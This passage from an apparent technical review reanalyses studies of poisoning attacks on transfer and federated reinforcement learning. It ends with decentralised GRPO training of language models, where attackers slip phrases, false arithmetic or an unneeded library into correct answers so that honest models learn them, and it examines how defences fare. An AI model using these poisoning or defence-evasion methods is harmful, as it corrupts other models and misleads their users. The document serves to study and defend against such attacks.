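| DoS Random Sybil | 0.7144 | 0.7150 | 0.7145 | 0.4912 |
| DoS Disruptive Sybil | 0.7129 | 0.7107 | 0.7134 | 0.4793 |
| Position variants | 0.8822 | 0.8774 | 0.8840 | 0.3741 |
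| Speed variants | 0.9135 | 0.8997 | 0.9062 | 0.3696 |

The clear damage at the source units almost disappeared in the units that learned from them. Adding a poisoned source never changed the F-score by more than 0.008, and in several cases the score went up. The unit that learned from the policy-induced source scored lower than the one that learned from the label-flipped source in three cases and higher in the other three. For Random Position, the unit with only genuine sources had the lowest score of the three that received experience, though the differences are tiny.

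Sedar and colleagues averaged the receiving unit's reward curves over three runs but did not report how much the detection scores varied between runs. Differences of a few thousandths in these scores could easily be due to chance.

There was no negative transfer in any row, but in the last four rows, a unit that learns alone is easy to outperform. Without transfer, the units in those rows caught about half of the malicious messages, the same as they would by tossing a coin.

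### How many genuine messages the unit flags

The F-score ignores genuine messages that the unit correctly accepts, so it doesn't measure how often the unit wrongly flags messages from honest drivers. Sedar and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from accuracy $A$, precision and recall.

Let $p$ be the share of messages that are malicious. The unit catches $pR$ of all messages as true positives and misses $p(1-R)$. Precision gives the number of false alarms for each true positive, which is $1/P - 1$, so false alarms make up $pR(1/P-1)$ of all messages. Missed attacks and false alarms together account for every error:

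$$1 - A = p\left[(1-R) + R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)\right]$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R(1/P-1)}$$

and dividing the false alarms by the share of genuine messages gives

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{pR(1/P-1)}{1-p}$$

For Random Position with genuine sources only, accuracy was 0.9920, precision 0.9756 and recall 0.9977. From these figures, the malicious share works out to about 29.4% and the false-alarm rate to about 1.0%.

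The next table applies the same calculation to every row. Each cell shows the miss rate, followed by the calculated false-alarm rate.

| Misbehaviour | With label-flipped source | With policy-induced source | Genuine only | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Position | 0.2% / 1.0% | 0.1% / 0.9% | 0.2% / 1.0% | 6.4% / 4.5% |
| Random Position Offset | 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.4% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 1.2% | 6.8% / 4.6% |
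| DoS Random Sybil | 0.9% / 96.4% | 1.3% / 93.8% | 0.7% / 95.2% | 48.9% / 49.5% |
| DoS Disruptive Sybil | 0.5% / 99.7% | 1.0% / 99.5% | 0.4% / 99.6% | 49.8% / 51.5% |
| Position variants | 1.4% / 10.4% | 2.2% / 10.5% | 1.2% / 10.3% | 49.1% / 50.7% |
| Speed variants | 1.8% / 7.1% | 1.4% / 8.7% | 1.6% / 8.0% | 50.5% / 50.0% |

The calculated malicious share is between 29% and 30% for the position and speed attacks, which fits the study's 30% of misbehaving vehicles. For the Sybil attacks, it is about 55% with transfer and 47% without. A higher share makes sense because Sybil vehicles flood the channel with messages. The two figures may differ because the units faced different mixes of messages, or because the published scores are averages that don't fit the formula exactly. The Sybil comparison with no transfer is therefore less precise than the others.

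For Random Position, transfer cut the false-alarm rate from about 4.5% to about 1%, whether or not one source was poisoned. It also cut the miss rate from 6.4% to about 0.2%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high on a real road, where misbehaviour is much rarer. If only 1% of messages were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the messages flagged by the unit with genuine sources would be false alarms, as would more than four fifths of those flagged by the unit that learned alone.

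### The unit that flagged almost everything

In the Sybil tests, the receiving unit had recall near 100%, but it also flagged about 95% of genuine messages for DoS Random Sybil and more than 99% for DoS Disruptive Sybil. These false alarms weaken Sedar and colleagues' description of an F-score of 0.71 as "effective identification of unseen attacks", for which they cite the high recall as further evidence.

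A detector that flagged every message would do about as well. Its recall would be 100% and its precision would equal the malicious share, so its F-score would be

$$F = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

When $p$ is 55.6%, as in the DoS Disruptive Sybil case, this is 0.714. The unit with only genuine sources scored almost the same, 0.7134, so the transfer gave it almost no ability to tell these malicious messages from genuine ones.

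Poisoning can't be the cause, because the false-alarm rate was just as high with only genuine sources. The rewards are a more likely explanation. Because $a > b$ and $d > c$, a confused unit earns more by flagging everything once the malicious share passes a threshold that is always below one half. At a share of 55%, such a unit should therefore learn to flag every message, whatever the exact reward values.

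These results also can't show whether a poisoned source would make the unit miss more unfamiliar attacks. A unit that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every attack, including any its source had learned to accept. So the scenario in which the receiving unit depends most on its sources is the least informative about poisoning.

The position and speed attacks provide a better test. Label flipping should cause missed attacks, and in three of those four cases the unit with a label-flipped source missed slightly more than the unit with only genuine sources. The largest increase was from 0.3% to 0.7%. With the policy-induced source, the miss rate rose from 1.2% to 2.2% for position variants but fell slightly for speed variants. The poisoning could have caused these increases, but so could a single unreported difference between runs.

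### Faster training, with or without poison

Sedar and colleagues also measured how many episodes the receiving unit took to match the best average reward of the unit that learned alone. The next table shows these counts, with each unit's best average reward in brackets.

| Misbehaviour | With label-flipped source | With policy-induced source | Genuine only | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Position | 122 (0.82) | 100 (1.02) | 96 (1.16) | 250 (0.20) |
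| Random Position Offset | 144 (1.52) | 98 (1.10) | 128 (1.16) | 250 (0.41) |
| DoS Random Sybil | 190 (2.22) | 201 (1.53) | 192 (3.06) | 250 (1.19) |
| DoS Disruptive Sybil | 168 (3.02) | 202 (2.38) | 208 (2.59) | 250 (1.52) |
| Position variants | 162 (1.17) | 166 (0.80) | 142 (1.81) | 250 (0.25) |
| Speed variants | 130 (1.78) | 111 (0.68) | 114 (1.82) | 250 (0.35) |

Transfer reduced the number of episodes by 17% to 62%. Neither attack was consistently worse, since the unit with the label-flipped source needed more episodes in three cases and the unit with the policy-induced source needed more in the other three. For DoS Disruptive Sybil, both units with a poisoned source needed fewer episodes than the one without.

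The savings may be somewhat overstated. The unit that learned alone has a count of 250 in every row, the full length of the run. An uneven reward curve is unlikely to peak in the last episode all six times, so Sedar and colleagues probably used the length of the run instead of the episode in which the unit reached its best reward. It is also unclear whether the counts include the trial episodes for each source's policy.

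Measured in minutes, the savings were larger, between 36% and 71%. An episode took about 15 seconds with transfer and about 20 without. The shorter time is odd, because collecting and filtering records from other units should add work.

The best rewards show a more consistent pattern than the training times. The unit with a policy-induced source reached a lower best reward than the unit with only genuine sources in all six cases, and a lower one than the unit with a label-flipped source in five. For speed variants, the best reward was 0.68 with a policy-induced source and 1.82 with only genuine sources. This is the strongest sign in the study that some of the damage from policy induction reached the receiving unit.

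The best reward is still weak evidence, because it is a single high point on a curve averaged over only three runs, and one lucky episode can change it. It also doesn't predict detection well. On the Sybil attacks, the units reached much higher rewards than on Random Position, even though they flagged nearly every genuine message. This is probably partly because traffic with more malicious messages offers more reward. A unit also loses reward during training when it takes random actions to explore. The low best rewards suggest that policy induction may have made the receiving unit's training worse without much affecting the final detector.

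### The missing unfiltered transfer

The receiving unit did well despite learning from a poisoned source, and Sedar and colleagues credit the sample shares and the filter. They may be right, but every mixed transfer used both protections, and the unit later returned to its own records. In no run did poisoned experience reach the unit unfiltered, so nobody knows whether it would have done any harm without these protections.

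The sample shares alone probably did little to protect the receiving unit, because the poisoned source still supplied at least a third of the transferred records if the experiments followed the printed rule. The filter could have done more, but its effect depends on which of the two printed versions the unit used. The records may also have been harmless from the start if the receiving unit computed their rewards from its own correct labels. Or they may have done early damage that ordinary training then repaired.

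The comparison between poisoned and genuine transfers also changes more than the presence of poison. Sedar and colleagues removed the poisoned source by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which also changes how many records come from each genuine source. Under the rule as printed, the mixed transfer has two sources and the genuine transfer has one. A poisoned source might do some harm while the extra variety in its records does some good, and the scores would reflect only the net effect.

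A cleaner experiment would give three sources equal shares, with no trust threshold and no filter. One run would use three genuine sources, and another would replace one of them with a poisoned version trained on the same traffic. The difference between the runs would measure the harm from the poisoned experience. Adding the threshold, unequal shares and the filter one at a time would then show which of them helps. Testing the detector just before it returns to ordinary training, and again at the end, would show how much of any damage that training undoes.

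## Poisoned members of a federation

The receiving unit in the roadside study could test each source's policy before learning from it. In a federation, the server combines the members' contributions into one policy and sends it to everyone, so honest members receive whatever a poisoned member has managed to add.

Members join a federation when their raw experience is too private or too bulky to share. Each round of training has three steps:

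1. The server sends the current policy, with parameters θ, to the members.
2. Each member follows the policy in its own environment and computes an update $g_i$, a change to θ that should raise its reward.
3. The server combines the updates and changes the policy accordingly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \cdot AR(g_1, \dots, g_n)$$

Here η is the learning rate and $AR$ is the aggregation rule, the method of combining updates. The simplest rule, FedAvg, takes their average.

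A false update from one member can reach every other member in the next round, even if everyone else's data is accurate. Honest members then collect experience with the damaged policy. If that policy leads them into bad situations, their records are accurate but come from a worse sample. But honest members also send corrections every round, so the outcome depends on whether the false updates outweigh those corrections.

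The federations described here use policy-based learners, which train on experience from the current policy. These learners have no replay memory that could retain false records, so the damage persists in the shared parameters instead.

### One false update in an average

Suppose five members each send an update for a single parameter. The table shows what happens when some of them send −10 instead of an honest value.

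| Updates received | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, −10 | −1.24 | 0.9 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, −10, −10 | −3.46 | 0.8 |
| 0.8, 0.9, −10, −10, −10 | −5.66 | −10 |

One false update reverses the sign of the average, and a larger one would move it further. The median falls only from 1.0 to 0.9, and it stays within the range of the honest members' values as long as most members are honest. A real policy has many parameters, and the server takes the median of each one separately.

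Another common rule, the trimmed mean, discards the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $c = 1$, it gives 0.9 when one update is false. When two are false, one of them remains after trimming and the result is −2.77. The server therefore has to trim at least as many values from each end as there are attackers.

### False rewards at one member

The first attacks designed for these federations falsified a member's experience. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) considered an attacker who can change the states, actions or rewards that a member records. For example, the attacker might buy a connected device that takes part in a federation and feed false signals to its sensors. But the experiments changed only the rewards, and *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi,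 2024) narrowed the definition to cover only those changes.

The attacker replaces the rewards $r$ from a stretch of experience with

$$\hat{r} = r - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\|\nabla_r J\|}$$

where $J$ is the quantity that the member's training tries to increase. The gradient shows how $J$ depends on each reward, and the attacker moves the rewards in the direction that lowers $J$ fastest. The division keeps the overall size of the change at ε, which was 1 in the main tests. If the attacker spread this evenly over 300 steps, the most that Ma and colleagues allowed in an episode, each reward would change by only about 0.06. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each step earns a reward of 1.

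For comparison, they also subtracted a random number between 0 and ε from each reward. By the printed formulas, the overall size of that change over 300 steps would be about 10, roughly ten times that of the chosen attack. The random attack still did less harm, and federations whose members used PPO learned almost as well under it as they did without an attack.

PPO members also train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the server combines the critics too. The poisoned member therefore trains a public critic on the false rewards, which it sends to the server, and a private critic on the true rewards, which helps the attacker choose the false ones. It keeps the private critic from round to round. Ma and colleagues argue that this is why their attack works better in a federation than the earlier one by Sun and colleagues, in which the critic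 restarts from the shared model before it has learned much.

With ε = 1, one poisoned member could damage a federation of three or four, depending on the task. With a simple policy-gradient method, the attack failed once the federation had five members. The attacker therefore needed to control between a quarter and a third of the federation. When Ma and colleagues kept this proportion fixed in CartPole, the attack worked in federations of up to 100 members. A single member could damage a federation of 100 when ε was 100, but such large false rewards should be easy to notice.

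These limits make sense if the server averages, because each of the $n$ members then has an influence on the result proportional to $1/n$. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, poisoning a single round lowers the shared policy's performance. The largest loss their theorem guarantees shrinks with the square of $n$. The proof assumes that each member takes one training step per round, but members took five in the 2024 experiments.

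The size of the loss is harder to judge because Ma and colleagues show only curves of average reward per episode and give no figures for the final difference. In 2023 they described the difference as very clear in CartPole but less clear in Inverted Pendulum, a similar balancing task.

They also tested whether false rewards could induce a chosen policy, such as always pushing the cart left, and report that this worked. Here they measured how closely the shared policy matched the attacker's target, which is more direct evidence of policy induction than a fall in reward.

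The defence is similar to the trust scoring of roadside sources. The server runs each member's policy for ten episodes and weights the member by the reward that policy earns. In a federation of two members, one of them poisoned, this worked in three simpler tasks but failed with the HalfCheetah robot. The weighting rule may be part of the reason, because it divides each member's reward by the total, and HalfCheetah can give negative rewards for running backwards. Rewards of 100 and −50, for example, produce weights of 2 and −1.

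The defence also needs a server that can run policies in the task itself. Ma and colleagues criticise other defences for giving the server this kind of access, because it can compromise members' privacy.

### Turning the direction of the combined update

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) say that attacks on members' environments and rewards are often impractical. They study model poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the members and can send any update from them. The attacker is most dangerous when it knows every member's update and the server's aggregation rule.

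Earlier attacks of this kind tried to move the combined update as far as possible from its honest value, but a larger shift can do less damage. Suppose the honest update is (1, 1). Changing it to (3, 3) moves it by 2.8 but keeps its direction, so the policy still improves along the same line. A change to (1, −1) is smaller, at 2, but it moves the second parameter the wrong way.

Fang and colleagues' Normalized attack therefore maximises the difference in direction:

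$$\left\| \frac{g}{\|g\|} - \frac{\hat{g}}{\|\hat{g}\|} \right\|$$

Here $g$ is the combined update without the attack and $\hat{g}$ is the combined update with it. The expression is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In each round, the attacker starts with the honest direction and adds a push against it, adjusting its strength by trial and error until the combined update turns as far as possible. The attacker then adjusts the length of the false updates in the same way.

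The attack's main target was FedPG-BR, an aggregation rule designed for federated reinforcement learning. FedPG-BR computes a median of the updates, accepts those close to it in direction and length, and averages them. It also uses an update from experience that the server collects itself. In tests with 30 members, 30% of them malicious, only the Normalized attack substantially damaged FedPG-BR in all three tasks. In CartPole, it reduced the shared policy's reward from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. It still reduced the reward to 242.6 when the attacker knew only the malicious members' updates.

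The median also did badly in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The attack reduced the agent's reward from 219.3 to −33.3. This is consistent with the five-member example above, because a median only keeps each parameter's change within the range of honest updates. An attacker can still push many parameters to the harmful end of that range at once, and repeat this every round.

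Some aggregation rules failed against a much simpler attack, in which malicious members acted at random. In Inverted Pendulum, this attack reduced the reward under trimmed-mean aggregation to 152.7 out of a possible 1,000.

### A vote among separately trained policies

As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the members into groups by identification number. Each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule, and the policies then vote on every action. If the actions are continuous, such as the force to apply to a cart, the system uses the geometric median of the proposed actions, which is the action with the smallest total distance from them.

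With five groups, the defended federation matched the reward of unattacked FedAvg in every task, both with and without an attack. The defence raised FedPG-BR's reward in CartPole under the Normalized attack from 101.4 to 500, and the trimmed mean's reward in Inverted Pendulum under the random-action attack from 152.7 to 1,000. It still worked in CartPole when 40% of members were malicious.

The proof behind the defence is simple. A malicious member can corrupt at most its own group's policy, so each one can take at most one vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up. If $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the votes for the leading action and the runner-up, the leading action still wins with up to

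$$n' = \left\lfloor \frac{v_x - v_y - b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious members. The term $b$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. When five policies agree unanimously, $n'$ is 2. If the vote is four to one it is 1, and if the vote is three to two the guarantee covers no malicious members at all.

For continuous actions, the theorem only limits how far an attack can move the final action. With five groups and two malicious members, the limit is six times the largest distance between any group's proposal and the combined action before the attack, so the error could be large when the groups disagree.

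The experiments included far more attackers than the guarantee covers. At 30%, nine of the 30 members were malicious, while the theorem covers at most two unless all the attackers fall into the same two groups. If members joined five equal groups at random, all nine attackers would land in just two groups only about once in 6,500 divisions. Usually, most or all groups would contain an attacker.

The good results rely partly on the aggregation rule inside each group, since FedAvg, which has no protection of its own, remained vulnerable even with the vote. The vote must help as well, because robust rules failed when used to train a single policy with the same share of malicious members. Perhaps the group policies make mistakes in different situations, so a wrong action rarely wins the vote.

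### Concentrating the attack on uncertain decisions

Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, tested a quieter attack on this kind of federation. It doesn't require any knowledge of other members or of the server's rule. In each round, a compromised member does the following:

1. Train normally and compute an honest update.
2. Find the states in which the policy was uncertain about what to do.
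3. Compute a change that would make a chosen action more likely in those states, and add it to the honest update.
4. Shrink or stretch the result to the length of the honest update, and clip each parameter's change to a range based on the member's own past updates.

Zheng and Chen measure uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. They select states where the entropy is above 90% of its maximum. With two possible actions, each then has a probability between about 32% and 68%. A small push can change the decision in such a state but would have little effect where the policy strongly favours one action.

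A pilot on LunarLander with FedPG-BR compared ways of choosing which states to attack, with the false update computed the same way each time. The reported return fell by 36.65 when the attacker used every state, by 91.99 with a random 5.7% of states, and by 148.17 with about 5.7% chosen by uncertainty. This suggests that the choice of states can matter more than their number.

The three figures aren't quite comparable. The first is the median of three runs, the second comes from a single run, and the third is both the result of that single run and a median of three runs. The table gives the loss of return in each run, including a later comparison in which the random attacker used 7.2% of states on average.

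| States used | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | −4.28 | 36.65 | 49.78 | 27.38 |
| Random 15% | −15.89 | 50.01 | 273.79 | 102.64 |
| Random 7.2% | 197.86 | 59.25 | 90.64 | 115.92 |
| Random 5.7% | 91.99 | not run | not run | |
| Most uncertain, 5.7% | 148.17 | 137.48 | 370.59 | 218.75 |

On average, choosing by uncertainty did almost twice as much damage as choosing at random. But in the first run, the random attacker with 7.2% of states did more damage than the uncertainty-based one. The first column also shows how noisy the results are. The damage from random choice was 91.99 with 5.7% of states and 197.86 with 7.2%, but with 15%, attacked training did slightly better than clean training. The three runs suggest that the choice of states matters, but they are too few to measure by how much.

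The 5.7% figure is the share of states used to compute the false update, not the share of training that the attacker poisoned. A compromised member sends a false update in every round in which it finds at least one uncertain state. Zheng and Chen average the push over the selected states and then fix the length of the update, so using every state spreads the push more thinly instead of making it stronger. A comparison between attacks still has to consider where they interfere as well as how often.

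### Why the same attack sometimes failed

The main test had 30 members, 10 of them compromised, and three random seeds for each setting. In half of the settings, Zheng and Chen used the defence from Fang and colleagues, with two compromised members in each of five groups. Every group therefore contained attackers, so the proven guarantee did not apply. In the other half, they trained a single policy. The tasks were LunarLander, CartPole and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part arm above a line. The table shows the average loss of return.

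| Task and setting | FedAvg | FedPG-BR | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, five groups | 79.90 | 218.75 | 175.83 | 173.96 |
| LunarLander, one policy | −57.19 | 288.01 | 434.35 | 193.38 |
| Acrobot, five groups | 120.50 | 194.80 | 151.17 | 323.97 |
| Acrobot, one policy | 351.17 | 70.63 | 284.87 | 312.97 |
| CartPole, five groups | 3.00 | 110.63 | 8.80 | 66.40 |
| CartPole, one policy | 1.63 | 114.27 | 42.80 | 5.87 |

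A LunarLander policy succeeds with a return of 200 or more, so in several of these cases the attack turned a successful policy into one that crashed. In CartPole, where the maximum return is 500, the attack had almost no effect in several settings. Some of the averages combine very different results. The loss of 110.63 for FedPG-BR with five groups is the average of three runs, which lost 139.5, 192.4 and 0.

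The negative figure for LunarLander means the attacked policy did better than the clean one, which happened in all three runs, by 39 to 71 points. Zheng and Chen treat this result as a limit of the attack but don't explain why the false updates helped.

Surprisingly, FedAvg, which has no protection, often did better than the robust rules. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the 20 honest updates for one parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the 10 compromised members all send a value 0.85σ below its centre. The average moves by 0.28σ, because only a third of the members are compromised. The median moves by about 0.67σ, to the lower quartile of the honest values. A median protects well against wild values, but it can do worse than an average when many members send false values that are slightly off in the same direction. This doesn't explain every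 result, since FedAvg suffered the largest loss of all in Acrobot.

The trimmed mean was also unlikely to remove all the false updates. Zheng and Chen trimmed one value from each end in groups with two compromised members, and five from each end in a single pool with ten. As in the five-member example, some false values remain if they all fall on the same side.

CartPole offers only two actions, so if some compromised members push towards "left" and others towards "right" when the policy is evenly split, their changes cancel out. Zheng and Chen therefore gave all compromised members the same target in this task. In LunarLander, which has four actions, they gave different groups different targets.

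Different targets can still do harm without winning the vote, by splitting the majority for the right action. In the worst LunarLander run with five groups, ties between the two leading actions rose from 7.9% of decisions to 38.0%. In one episode, two group policies chose to fire the main engine, two chose to do nothing, and one chose a side engine. The tie went to doing nothing while the craft was falling, and the craft later crashed.

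The method is less promising for continuous actions. In one common design, the policy has the same uncertainty in every state, so the attacker can't use uncertainty to choose which states to target. In another, almost every state counts as uncertain during training. Exploratory tests on a continuous version of LunarLander gave mixed results, and the attack sometimes improved the policy.

### False alarms about members

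Except in the targeted-policy test of Ma and colleagues, these studies measure damage only as lost return. Their tasks involve balancing, landing or moving a robot, so they contain no malicious or genuine cases to misclassify. The results therefore can't show whether a poisoned federation of roadside detectors would raise more false alarms or miss more attacks.

But a federation's server can raise a different kind of false alarm by rejecting an honest member's update. Zheng and Chen measured this for two defences on LunarLander with five groups and FedPG-BR. The first defence compares the direction of each update with the round's median. It rejected only about a third of the compromised members' updates, and the attack still reduced return by 49 to 154 points.

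The second defence gathers evidence about each member over many rounds. It detected about 98% of the updates from compromised members but rejected 23% to 32% of those from honest members. With twice as many honest members as compromised ones, at least three in ten rejected updates came from honest members. The median loss of return fell to 38 points, although one run still lost 82.

These false alarms reduce performance even when nobody is attacking, because the server throws away useful experience. With no compromised members, a federation using this defence reached 88.6% of its normal return, just short of the 90% that Zheng and Chen had required in advance.

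## Poisoned answers in decentralised training of language models

The members of a federation send numbers, which a server can average, trim or compare with a median. Some systems for training language models exchange written answers instead, which have no median. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2026; first released in November 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by sending correct answers with unwanted content added, which the honest participants' models learn to reproduce. In the most successful tests, the unwanted content appeared in all of the honest models' answers after as few as 50 training iterations.

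### Reinforcing answers that beat the group's average

These systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a reward $r_i$, which the training program converts into an advantage:

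$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of PPO's critic, so it doesn't need to train a second large network. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16.

For a mathematics problem, a program usually checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model writes four answers and only one is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

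| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.58 |

The exact values depend on how the program calculates the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) also points out. With one right answer out of four, dividing the sum of squared differences by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. With two right answers and division by four, the advantages would be 1 and −1. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. A right answer therefore has the most influence when the others in its group are wrong.

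Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Leaving out the limits that GRPO places on large changes to the policy, the update is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ is an answer, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $o_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$. Nothing in this formula separates the tokens that made the answer right from those that merely happened to be in it.

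### Exchanging answers

In decentralised GRPO, each participant trains its own model on answers from all the others. Sending these answers as text takes much less bandwidth than sending updates to a large model's parameters, so the participants can use ordinary internet connections.

Participants can divide the work in two ways. Suppose four participants want to train on eight prompts, with 12 answers to each. In the whole-group arrangement, each participant picks two prompts and writes all 12 answers to both. In the shared-group arrangement, the participants agree on the eight prompts and each writes three answers to every prompt. Either way, each participant contributes 24 answers. Blagoev and colleagues call these arrangements "vertical" and "horizontal", respectively. Whole groups need less coordination, while shared groups contain more varied answers.

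*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind from Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training. A participant shares a question, its correct answer and a whole group of attempts. Other participants score the attempts with their own reward functions and train on them as if their own models had written them, however unlikely those models would have been to do so.

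In a test, eight small models earned 94% more total reward when half of their training groups came from other participants than when they trained alone. When three quarters came from others, the gain fell to 68% and performance fluctuated, even though every participant was honest. Amico and colleagues suspect that the better models were learning from worse models' answers.

They also found that they didn't need a separate reward for correct formatting, because the format the scoring program expected spread through the group almost immediately. Correct formatting helps an answer earn its reward, since the program has to find the final answer in the text. The attacks spread content in the same way, except that the content contributes nothing to the reward.

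### Unwanted content in a correct answer

In one modified answer from Blagoev and colleagues, a shopper starts with \$47 and spends \$8 on bread. The answer gives the cost of the milk as 2 × \$2 = \$5, but the next line adds \$8 and \$4, and the final result is the correct \$35. A program that checks only the final result gives this answer full marks. GRPO then reinforces the whole answer, including the false multiplication.

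The update is largest for tokens that the honest model would rarely write. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the update to the network's score for that token is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.05 for a token that the model would choose 95% of the time, and almost 1 for a token that it would choose once in 10,000 times. In an otherwise ordinary answer, much of the update therefore reinforces the unwanted part, which probably helps to explain why the attacks work so quickly.

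The attacker needs answers that earn the reward. These are easy to produce when participants receive the correct answers with the questions, as in Gensyn's system. Blagoev and colleagues also tested a version in which nobody receives the correct answers. The attacker then has a model write several solutions, takes the most common result as correct, and adds the unwanted content to a solution with that result. In the two attacks they tested this way, the method worked about as well as having the correct answers.

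### Four attacks on a small model

The main experiments trained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In the coding task, the model had to solve mathematical questions by writing short Python programs. The table shows what the attacker added and how the participants divided the work.

| Attack | Unwanted content | Arrangement |
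|---|---|---|
| Text | The phrase "All hail to the thief" in the reasoning | Shared groups |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5 | Whole groups |
| Code | An unnecessary library for basic calculations | Shared groups |
| Length | Needlessly long but correct reasoning | Whole groups |

The code attack could be the most dangerous in practice, because an attacker who controls a library can put harmful code in it. The arithmetic attack needs whole groups, because the attacker has to pick questions in which two twos naturally come up.

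Except for the length attack, success is measured by the share of honest models' answers that contain the unwanted content. *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's own summary of the work, reports that the text attack spread almost completely within 20 rounds when 25% of participants were malicious. Before the 15th iteration, honest models often wrote phrases that were a word or two off, which Blagoev and colleagues counted as failures. They also tried to make models begin every sentence with a different phrase, "Gleeb Glorp Glub".

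This measure counts the behaviour that the attacker wanted, whereas the Pong experiment recorded only lost reward. The honest models wrote the phrase in response to ordinary prompts, so it came from what they had learned and not from an altered input. However, the attackers kept sending poisoned answers throughout, so the results don't show how long the behaviour would last after the attackers left.

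The honest models' own reward fell substantially under the code attack but only slightly under the text attack, so an operator who watched the reward could easily miss the phrase. Under the arithmetic attack, one honest model answered a question in which two people each took two rides at six tickets a ride. It added 2 and 2 to get 5, so it charged them 30 tickets instead of 24 and gave a total of 66 instead of 60. Accuracy fell sharply on held-out questions that called for this kind of sum.

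In this case the reward works against the attack. The attacker hides the false sum by continuing with the right number, but the honest model carries the error through to a wrong result and receives no reward. Blagoev and colleagues counted only answers containing 2 + 2 = 5 as successes. The success rate was higher when they also counted other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3.

### How many answers the attacker has to poison

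More poisoned answers in a group reinforce the unwanted content more often, but they also raise the group's average and so reduce each answer's advantage. If a fraction $f$ of the answers are poisoned and earn 1, and all the others earn 0, the total push towards the poisoned answers is

$$f \times \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

This is greatest, at 0.5, when half of the answers are poisoned, and is still 0.4 when one fifth are. Poisoning a whole group would be useless, because the answers would all earn the same reward. An attacker who supplies whole groups can avoid this by including some wrong answers.

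In a shared group, the attacker can't control how well the others do. The next table extends the calculation to a group in which a quarter of the answers are poisoned and some of the honest answers are also right.

| Honest answers that are right | Advantage of a poisoned answer | Total push towards poisoned answers | Share of right answers that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.73 | 0.43 | 100% |
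| 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | 77% |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.07 | 27% |

A shared-group attack should therefore work best early in training or on difficult questions, when most honest answers are wrong. As the honest models improve, training reinforces the poisoned answers less strongly, and more of the reinforced answers are clean. Blagoev and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar calculation with normally distributed rewards.

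Their experiments are consistent with this. When participants shared each group, the text attack failed if the proportion of malicious participants was very low. When malicious participants supplied whole groups, the arithmetic attack lost very little of its effect as their number fell. The two attacks also differ in their unwanted content, so the arrangement may not explain the entire difference. Running the text attack at the same low proportions in both arrangements would isolate the effect of the arrangement.

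Blagoev and colleagues also repeated the attacks on a model with three billion parameters. The success rate passed 50% after 20 iterations, and the length attack worked much better than it had on the smaller model, perhaps because larger models can write longer chains of reasoning. Most of the attacks took longer to succeed, which fits the calculation above, since a better model gets more answers right without help. The code attack was less successful than they expected, and they suggest that larger models may quickly correct the bad behaviour. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a leading model.

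### Checking answers before training on them

GRPO can penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but Blagoev and colleagues found that this defence gave minimal protection and made honest training worse. They also decided against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because a model that is just starting to learn needs its few lucky successes.

If all participants have the same model, each can check whether that model could have written an incoming answer. In these experiments, honest models chose only from their 50 most likely tokens, so a token outside those 50 is suspicious. This check stopped the text and code attacks. It didn't stop the arithmetic attack, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Gensyn reports that the check caught only about 20% of such answers. The length attack also passed, because the trained model itself wrote the long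 answers. The check should become less useful once honest models have started to learn an unwanted phrase, because the phrase is then no longer unlikely.

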